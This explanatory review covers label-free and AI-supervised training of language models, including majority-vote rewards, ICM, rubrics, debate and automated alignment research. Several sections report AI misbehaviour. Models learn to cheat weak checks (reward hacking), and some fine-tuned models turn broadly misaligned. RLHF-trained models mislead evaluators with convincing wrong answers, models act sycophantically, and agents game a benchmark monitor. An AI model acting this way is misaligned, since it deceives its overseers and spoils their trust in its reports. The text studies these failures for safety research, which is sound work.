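R1-Zero still needed questions with known answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both set the problems and solve them. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out one of the three from the others, and Python checks its answer. For instance, if a program reverses a word and adds its length to the end, the input "cat" gives "tac3". The model might have to predict "tac3", find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

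The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. The reward is one minus the share of attempts that succeed, or zero if all or none succeed. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the reward is 0.75, and if 7 of 8 succeed, it is 0.125.

Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen family this way. Average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 points for the general model and 15.2 for the coding model, although none of the training problems were mathematics problems in the usual sense. On mathematics and coding combined, the method beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-curated examples by an average of 1.8 points. Gains increased with model size, with coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall.

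People supplied the three types of problem, the reward formula, the final tests and Python, which is an exceptionally reliable way to check answers. No equivalent program can test whether a letter of condolence works. The reward also covers only setting and solving problems. When the researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it occasionally produced reasoning they found alarming, and they called for further work on safety.

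### Majority votes and self-made scores

A model can also produce its own labels by voting. In *TTRL* (2025), the model answers each question many times, and training rewards every answer that matches the most common one, so no human has to label anything. *TTRL* reports strong performance after training on each benchmark separately, using the test questions without their answers. A gain on those questions is less impressive than the same gain on new ones.

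Voting works because a model can be wrong most of the time and still give the right answer more often than any other. Suppose it gives the correct answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 20% of the time. With enough attempts, the correct answer will nearly always win the vote, and training will make it more common. But if the correct answer comes up 30% of the time and one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, training rewards the wrong answer, making it more common and more likely to win the next vote. Eventually the model may stop giving the correct answer at all, and then further voting can't restore it.

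Several follow-ups describe this problem. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a popular wrong answer gaining votes from round to round, and uses software tools to check answers before they count toward the vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the winning answer may reflect a systematic bias, especially on hard questions, and that voting discards all the other information in the attempts. The method in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how large the majority is and how often the winning answer changes. These are useful warning signs, but they can't by themselves distinguish a model that has settled on a wrong answer from one that has mastered the question, because both have a large, stable majority.

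Models that reward their own answers to open-ended requests face a similar difficulty. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes "self-rewarding" models, which repeatedly improve their own feedback, and related systems whose scoring criteria change as the model learns. Shan and Shao warn that the criteria can drift and that errors can feed back into training.

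### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, compared training without labels directly with training on human ones. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of true-or-false labels that make sense together. It gives each possible set a score:

U = α · (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

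Mutual predictability measures how well the base model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts. The paper's example has four statements: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests, and the reverse of each. The rule against contradictions allows only one statement in each pair to be labeled true. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless gives a high score because each label makes the other easier to predict. The opposite labels are also consistent with each other, but they fit less well with how the base model's training text uses the word "harmless".

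ICM usually starts from about eight random labels. It then adds or changes one label at a time, fixes contradictions, and keeps any change that raises the score. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" tested ICM on Llama 3 base models, using the 8-billion-parameter model for school mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter model for misconceptions and preferences. The table compares accuracy after training on three kinds of labels.

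| Task | Labels supplied with the data | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

For helpful and harmless answers, each human training label came from one person, while a majority of four people decided the correct answers in the test. ICM therefore predicted people's collective judgment slightly better than training on individual judgments did, but people still defined what counted as correct.

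The blog posts differ because the correct answers come from the bloggers' own profiles. Five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, and prompting the model with human labels did not bring out its full ability. This is good evidence that human labels can limit a model's performance on tasks that people do poorly.

Wen and colleagues also tried ICM on a commercial model. They used it with the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant using a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two scored about the same on average, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants, so the experiment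 doesn't show which one people would have preferred. Anthropic probably trained that reward model partly on human preferences, in which case the evaluation also relied on human feedback.

ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers asked it to judge poems by a rule it had no way to discover, which was to prefer the ones that mention the sun. The base model has learned a lot about what people in general consider a good poem, but it has no information about one particular person's preference for the sun. Wen and colleagues say that people would still have to write the principles for an assistant and check that the model interprets them as intended. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such failures, which is that methods like ICM succeed when the base model's expectations are already close to the process that produces the right labels.

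A 2026 stress test suggests that this condition can fail in more serious cases than poetry. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a cheaper relative of ICM and several methods that read a model's internal activity. They found that:

- Adding a note that some character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points.
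- When the prompt asked whether political statements were true, almost every method sorted them by political leaning instead.
- When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless computer commands, no unsupervised method reliably recognised malicious ones. The best result came from a method trained on labelled examples of a much easier task, and only with the larger of two models.
- The methods were about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics.

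The researchers did not test methods that fine-tune the model, as ICM did in its main experiments, and some of their datasets were artificial. Still, they added these problems to tasks that had labels, so they could see the methods fail. A developer who uses such a method because no labels exist might not notice that it has failed.

### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve after training even if the reward taught it nothing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, whether or not its answers were correct. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

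One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on meaningless rewards leads such a model to retrieve stored answers. Another proposed explanation is clipping, a limit on how far each update can change the model, which may favour habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. But some researchers think this effect is too small to explain the gains, and report gains in other model families. Part of an apparent gain might also come from learning the expected format, since *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's starting score can change substantially with the formatting instructions.

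*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. The researchers took copies of a model saved at different stages of its development and trained them with random rewards and with correct ones. The earliest copies hardly improved with either. Later copies improved with correct rewards, and some from mid-training, a still later stage, reached high accuracy even with random rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so these copies must already have had most of the ability they needed.

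Large gains without labels on a Qwen model are weak evidence for a method unless the experiment includes a random-reward baseline or the method also works on other model families. Wen and colleagues did better than most here. They used Llama and Claude, and found that labels with random errors did more harm than ICM's labels of the same accuracy.

Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether verifiable rewards ever add abilities or only bring out existing ones. According to Wen and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yue and others found that base models can match or beat their trained versions if each gets enough attempts. For example, a base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise the success rate to 80% per attempt, but the base model could already solve the problem.

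That is a fair point about where the ability comes from, but a user who gets only one answer would notice the difference between 2% and 80%. Some of the base model's rare successes could also be lucky guesses. DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's training as unlocking potential already in the base model. Either way, R1-Zero did not need people to compare its answers. But if reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has, its results depend heavily on the text by people and other models that the base model learned from.

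### Rubrics for work without an answer key

For writing, medical advice or research reports, a generative reward model or an AI grader with a rubric replaces the answer key. How much human judgment remains depends on where the grading criteria come from.

| Source of the rubric | What people supply | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Criteria and weights for every question | Can cover dangers that only a specialist would notice | Expensive, and the work starts again with each question |
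| A model with a reference answer | The reference answer, if experts wrote it | Did about as well as human-written rubrics in the health experiment by Gunjal and colleagues | Misses whatever the reference answer misses |
| A model without one | Only the question, or not even that | Cheapest | Scored about four points lower in the same experiment |
| A model trained on human preferences | Choices between pairs of answers | Can write criteria for new questions | Learns only what influenced people's choices |

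Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, tried the last approach. They collected over 5,000 research questions and two AI-written reports on each. At least three of sixteen experts, all with a master's degree or higher, judged which report in each pair was better. The researchers then trained a model to write grading rubrics. The model received +1 if an AI grader using its rubric scored the experts' choice higher, and −1 otherwise. It received a further reward if another AI judge rated the rubric well, and lost a point if software couldn't read the rubric.

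The weights can decide which report scores higher. Suppose a rubric has one criterion for accuracy, with a weight of 3, and one for style, with a weight of 1. The experts' favourite scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for style, and the other report scores 0.6 and 0.9. The weighted averages are 0.725 and 0.675, so the rubric ranks the experts' favourite first and earns its reward. With equal weights, the other report would score higher, at 0.75 to 0.65.

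These learned rubrics predicted the experts' choices better than generic rubrics or rubrics from models without this training. Research systems trained on them also improved on a public benchmark, where AI judges again did the marking. Lv and colleagues didn't compare their rubrics with ones that experts had written for each question, so it isn't clear how much an expert would add. They did show that a model can turn a limited number of simple human choices into detailed criteria for many new questions, which reduces the amount of human feedback but doesn't remove it.

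Even a good rubric needs a grader to apply it, and changes in wording or format can change the scores, as Shan and Shao point out. DeepSeek avoided reward models for R1-Zero because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. For R1, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because longer training with them risked reward hacking. A method that runs for 10,400 steps with an answer key may therefore work for far fewer steps with a judge.

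### When the model learns to cheat

Exact checks can fail too. For example, a program that always returns 55 will pass a test that checks only the tenth Fibonacci number. *Checking the Checkers* finds that a model must be capable enough to discover such a weakness before it can exploit it. A check that has worked with a weak model may therefore fail with a stronger one. The paper also finds that model families differ. Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

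Some experiments suggest that learning to cheat can make a model behave badly in other ways. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers led by MacDiarmid trained models in the company's production coding environments and also fine-tuned them on synthetic documents, which are written to teach a model particular information. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that they found strong and consistent "emergent misalignment", meaning harmful behaviour well beyond the original task. Betley and others had earlier found the same kind of effect after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. Some of those models gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved.

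*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* reports a different result, in an experiment that used only reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar tasks, but it didn't become broadly misaligned. The synthetic documents might account for the difference, though the two experiments probably differed in other ways too.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a clear rise in misalignment scores around the time models began to cheat, and no such rise in runs where they never learned to. The effect almost disappeared when the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable in that setting, a technique known as inoculation prompting. Teaching the model the same idea through synthetic documents did not protect it, even though it then endorsed the idea when questioned. The wider harm therefore seems to depend on both the cheating and how the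 training frames it.

These experiments are a strong argument against relying on an automatic check alone. A model that cheats gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, so the training score can't be used to distinguish them. The researchers found the wider effects only because they tested for them separately. Those tests could also be automatic, but someone has to think of what to test for.

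### The argument for learning from experience

David Silver, known for the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, think AI should depend much less on human judgment. Their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), from Amii, which hosted a talk by Sutton, describes this as moving beyond learning solely from human data. According to Physics World, Silver said at a forum in Heidelberg that supplying existing human knowledge leaves open the deepest question for AI, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems".

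They object to human feedback because people judge an action before its results are known. Suppose a system proposes a new way to grow wheat. An agronomist who reads the plan can reward it only if it looks promising to her. If it is better than anything she understands, she may mark it down, and the system learns to propose methods that agronomists already believe in. Basing the reward on the harvest would avoid this limitation. The blog experiment supports the argument on a small scale, since the model did much better without labels from people who were right 60% of the time.

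But a harvest measures only yield, and a farmer also cares about the soil, the cost and the neighbour's water supply. A system rewarded for yield alone may learn to sacrifice the rest. Somebody has to decide what to measure and how to weigh it, even if nobody ever rates a plan. Games make this decision look easier than it is because their rules already define winning. Absolute Zero had a similar advantage, since running a Python program shows what it returns, although that doesn't show whether anyone should run it.

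One reply to the essay, *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that ordinary correction may be enough for current systems. It argues that if OpenAI's o3 can learn that correct mathematical answers are good, it can learn in the same way that flagrant lying and cheating are bad. The reply is concerned with future systems in which reinforcement learning has a much more central role. Subtle lies are also harder to penalise than flagrant ones, because a developer needs a person or a program that can recognise them as false, and that gets harder once the system has learned things that nobody else knows.

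## Experiments on whether people can supervise models that know more than they do

The main worry about human feedback on hard tasks is that a rater who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one will probably choose the one that looks right. A model trained on those choices may then learn to give convincing answers instead of correct ones. The worry is plausible, but the best-known experiment behind it is weaker than it first seemed.

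### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the answers of two small models before and after reinforcement learning. One model answered questions about long stories. It picked one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions.

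For the stories, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such stories and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena, later known as LMArena.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
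| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than random guessing. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs the models wrote after training than on those written before it, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors.

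The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators tended to try. On one problem, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easy to find.

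The programming model's reinforcement learning used no human labels. Instead, an automatic check rewarded each program that passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this check to imitate hurried reviewers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A weak automatic check can therefore cause the same problems as weak human judgment. When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

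### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later ICLR Blogposts article that tried to repeat the story experiment, found serious faults in the setup. The training software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was right.

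The replicators gave both models the full text, switched to a newer model that could read it all, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. According to ICLR Blogposts, the original team replied that real supervisors also lack time and information.

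That reply is partly persuasive, because raters often judge answers without reading the source. But the evaluators in this experiment had the whole story and the model in training had only a small part of it, so the model knew less than its supervisors. The original story result suggests that a model may learn to bluff when it can't find the right answer and the judge training it can't recognise that answer. A model that knows the answer can earn the reward more easily by giving it than by bluffing, if the judge can recognise a true answer at least some of the time.

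The replication has limits too. It covered one of the three setups and no human evaluators took part. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but the replicators doubt that this explains most of the programming result. They also accept that training on human approval can encourage models to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. (OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of sycophancy.)

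### Do raters reward agreement?

Sycophancy is easier to trace to its source because researchers can examine the preference labels. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

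They then had GPT-4 describe how the answers in 15,000 pairs, which crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness, differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model used those features to predict which answer the worker had chosen, and was right 71.3% of the time. Agreement with the user was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The workers also favoured truthful answers.

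A second test used 266 common misconceptions. For each, a model wrote a convincing answer that agreed with the user and a helpful one that explained the mistake. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They erred because they couldn't tell which argument was true, not because they liked being agreed with, since they didn't hold the misconceptions themselves.

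Even a small preference can have a large effect once training amplifies it. Under the standard RLHF objective, the best policy for a prompt with a false claim satisfies

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp((r_agree − r_correct)/β)

If 55% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with a user's false claim, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β at 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that agreed with the claim 20% of the time now agrees 65% of the time. If only 45% of raters prefer agreement, the rate falls from 20% to about 3%. The most important factor is therefore whether more than half of raters prefer agreement when the user is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out more general conditions for this effect and proposes a correction, which is to choose the policy closest to the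 usual RLHF result that is no more sycophantic than the starting model.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta have since studied when raters prefer agreement, in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They used an AI grader to rate how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim warranted agreement. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of a test set.

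| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equal | Preferred answer agrees less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to the site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the gap comes from cases where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured it by 3.4, while the Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3. This is fairly good evidence that human labels don't have to reward flattery, and that the choice of raters and instructions matters a great deal. Labels could still encourage flattery, though, because a reward model that mostly sees users who are right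 could learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these datasets, so their study doesn't show how often that happens.

Training on AI feedback can also make models sycophantic. In one experiment, Claude Opus wrote grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small Llama models trained on 20 such rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics for the opposite values. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause problems. Among values picked at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how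 common it is. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge may therefore get sycophancy even from a rubric that sounds kind.

### Critiques

When errors are hard for people to find, another model can look for them. This critique model lists the faults in an answer, and a person checks the list. This helps because checking a specific complaint is often much easier than finding the fault. A reviewer might read a hundred lines of code and see nothing wrong, but if she is told that line 40 fails on an empty input list, she can test it in a minute.

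In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI tested a critic, a language model that reviews model-written code. Contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human-written ones 63% of the time when the errors had occurred naturally in a model's code. The critic also found more bugs than paid reviewers did, including errors in training data that people had rated flawless.

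However, critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, and a reviewer who believes such a report may reject good code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. People in that experiment helped mainly by rejecting false reports, which a reviewer who can't judge the reports couldn't do. As Wen and colleagues note, most tests of such assistance also don't use subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

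### Debate

A reviewer who uses a critic must also decide whether to trust it. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winning model, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. According to Dung and Mai, the method assumes that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. There are proofs that, under idealised conditions, honest argument wins even when the debaters are much stronger than the judge.

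In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used the same collection of stories as the experiment on misleading answers. Only the debaters could read the story, but software marked which of their quotations appeared in it. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. AI judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

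That is a large improvement for judges who knew less than the models they were judging. But these judges lacked only the text, and a verified quotation gives them part of it in a form anyone can understand. Two paragraphs from each side can't make up for a judge's lack of ten years of training in chemistry. The misconception test by Sharma and colleagues was somewhat like a one-round debate, because people saw a case for the truth next to a case for the error and couldn't look anything up. They did worse as the questions got harder. Checkable evidence may be as important to debate as an opponent.

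### Training a strong model on weak labels

The third approach, weak-to-strong training, allows for mistakes by the supervisor. A weaker supervisor labels the data, and the developer hopes that the stronger model will learn what the supervisor meant without copying the supervisor's errors. This can work if the strong model already learned the right concept in pretraining, so that the labels only need to indicate which concept is meant. As with AI labels, consistent errors are a bigger danger than random ones.

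Researchers usually test the idea with a small model in place of the person, and measure

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor)

For example, a student that reaches 75% accuracy has recovered half the gap between its supervisor's 60% and the 90% the strong model would reach with correct labels. According to Dung and Mai, the first such study, by Burns and others in 2023, found that students beat their supervisors, but not on every task. Results improved when the training also reinforced the student's own predictions.

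In April 2026, Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise models smarter than people. According to the news report *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the gap in five days. Human researchers had recovered 23% in seven days. The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

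The 97% is an impressive result about research, but it is weaker evidence about human supervision. The experimenters needed correct labels to calculate the gap. If nobody could check the answers, they could not have computed the score the agents were trying to raise. A small model's mistakes may also differ from a person's. The model might confuse two similar words, while a person might believe a wrong answer because it sounds confident, and a method that filters out the first kind of mistake may keep the second.

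### Automated researchers against human ones

A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and hiding uncertainty. For each failure, they selected three to five benchmarks on which AI agents tried to improve scores, and one more that the agents never saw.

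Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents couldn't use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. About three-quarters of the methods trained the small model partly on its own outputs.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 34% overall, compared with 47% for an ordinary average, and one that closed none of the gap on even one benchmark would score zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

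The top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the distance and the human researchers closed 20%.

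Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours and one attempt, and didn't learn how their idea scored before submitting it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which overstates how good it is. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about 2 points each, the luckiest would score about 5 points too high. That is far too little to explain the gap between 85 and 20, but the lack of feedback could explain a good deal of it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check for damage, and a researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

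In a fairer test of human insight, agents started from a person's idea in 30 runs and without one in another 30. The results were about the same, so the agents may not need people to suggest methods for this kind of task.

The agents did need people to decide what to improve and how to measure it. When they optimised for only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to others, so it mattered that someone had chosen several different measures. An AI monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in some they built training data that imitated a benchmark. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the monitor was the same model as the agents, and the count includes only the cheating it noticed.

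The researchers first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) covers the opposite case, research tasks with no trustworthy measure of success. It argues that automated research on these tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model.

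### Replace the raters or give them a different job?

One reading of these results is that human labels are becoming the weaker signal and developers should replace them. People accept confident mistakes, and they can't reliably tell what is true when faced with hard misconceptions. A language model trained without labels guessed the sex of bloggers far better than human annotators did. If AI judges are already more accurate, adding human labels may only add human errors, and this problem will get worse as models improve.

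The other reading is that people should set the criteria and check samples instead of judging every answer. The August study fits this well, since people picked the failures and the benchmarks and the agents did the rest. So does the rubric that rewarded flattery, a flaw a person could have spotted by reading one sentence. On this view, having people judge thousands of answers in three minutes each was always a poor use of human judgment, and the experiments only show the extent of the problem.

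Most of the existing evidence fits both readings. The second depends on people being able to recognise an error when they take the time to look, and under the first they can't. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a serious error and a person checks 300 at random. If she recognises every error she sees, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she accepts 70% of wrong answers, as the evaluators did in the worst case in the 2024 experiment, the chance falls to 59%. If she accepts every wrong answer because the model knows a field that she doesn't, she won't find any errors, however many answers she checks.

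An experiment could separate the two readings by using questions whose answers become known only later, such as whether a new compound works or a program survives a year of use. Developers would train one model with AI judges that also write the criteria and choose the tests. They would train a second with the same judges, but experts would write the criteria, check random samples with the help of critiques or debate, and change the criteria when they found a fault. Nobody would tell either group in advance which failures to look for. If the second model was no more accurate or safe once the true answers came in, and this held as the models grew more capable, the result would favour replacing people. If the experts caught errors that every AI judge had missed, it would favour moving people to writing criteria and checking samples. The August study couldn't settle this because people had named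 the ten failures before the agents began.

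## Measured hallucination rates and the effect of controls

People who supervise a model have fewer errors to catch if it rarely makes things up. Testing companies now publish hallucination rates for many major models, and by some measures the rates have fallen sharply in the past year. But the tests count different kinds of error, and on some of them a model can get an excellent score by answering very few questions.

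### Three kinds of test

Recall tests consist of short factual questions that the model must answer without a search engine or documents. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs one called AA-Omniscience. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an AI system wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software, and filtered out ambiguous ones. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the answer. For example, one question is about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

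SimpleQA Verified, which Google researchers released in 2025, works similarly. The researchers selected its 1,000 questions from an older OpenAI test and corrected them.

Faithfulness tests give a model a document and check whether the document supports its answer. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has models summarise articles and uses a detection model to find statements that the articles don't support. When it switched to longer and harder articles in late 2025, several leading reasoning models had hallucination rates above 10%. Google's FACTS suite, from December 2025, combines a faithfulness test with tests of recall, web search and questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score at launch, 68.8%. In the faithfulness test, AI judges first reject answers that don't address the request, because a model could otherwise avoid errors by writing almost nothing.

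Those scores are for 2025 models and are a poor guide to current ones. A faithful summary can also be wrong, because it repeats errors in the source document, such as an incorrect drug dose.

A third kind of test has models produce longer work from many sources. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the GDP.pdf test has 100 professional tasks based on 4,592 pages of documents, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra passed 31% of attempts and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 27%. A model can meet most criteria and still have a low pass rate. With about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one 91% of the time, independently, would pass only about 30% of attempts. An attempt may also fail because it leaves something out, even if it states nothing false.

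Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, deals with false statements more directly. The model reads case documents and writes memos, disclosure schedules and similar papers. In the earlier version, one AI judge marked the work against a rubric. The current version uses three judges and also compares the work with the source documents. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every criterion in the rubric. This change is sensible because a memo can meet them all and still contain an invented date.

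MLCR-AA, a test based on long medical records, fails an answer if at least two of its three AI judges find it incomplete or find a claim that contradicts the record. This rule may miss some hallucinations, since an invented allergy might not contradict anything in the record.

### How the measure changes the ranking

Suppose two models are given the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 600 right and 350 wrong, and abstains on 50. Model B gets 550 right and 150 wrong, and abstains on 300.

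| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 60% | 55% | A |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 35% | 15% | B |
| Wrong answers out of questions attempted | 36.8% | 21.4% | B |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 87.5% | 33.3% | B |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 25 | 40 | B |
| F1 score | 61.5% | 64.7% | B |

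On accuracy alone, A wins, and this is how most benchmarks rank models. Every other measure in the table favours B. (F1, the main score for SimpleQA Verified, is twice the number of right answers divided by the number of questions plus the number attempted. For A, that is 1,200/1,950.)

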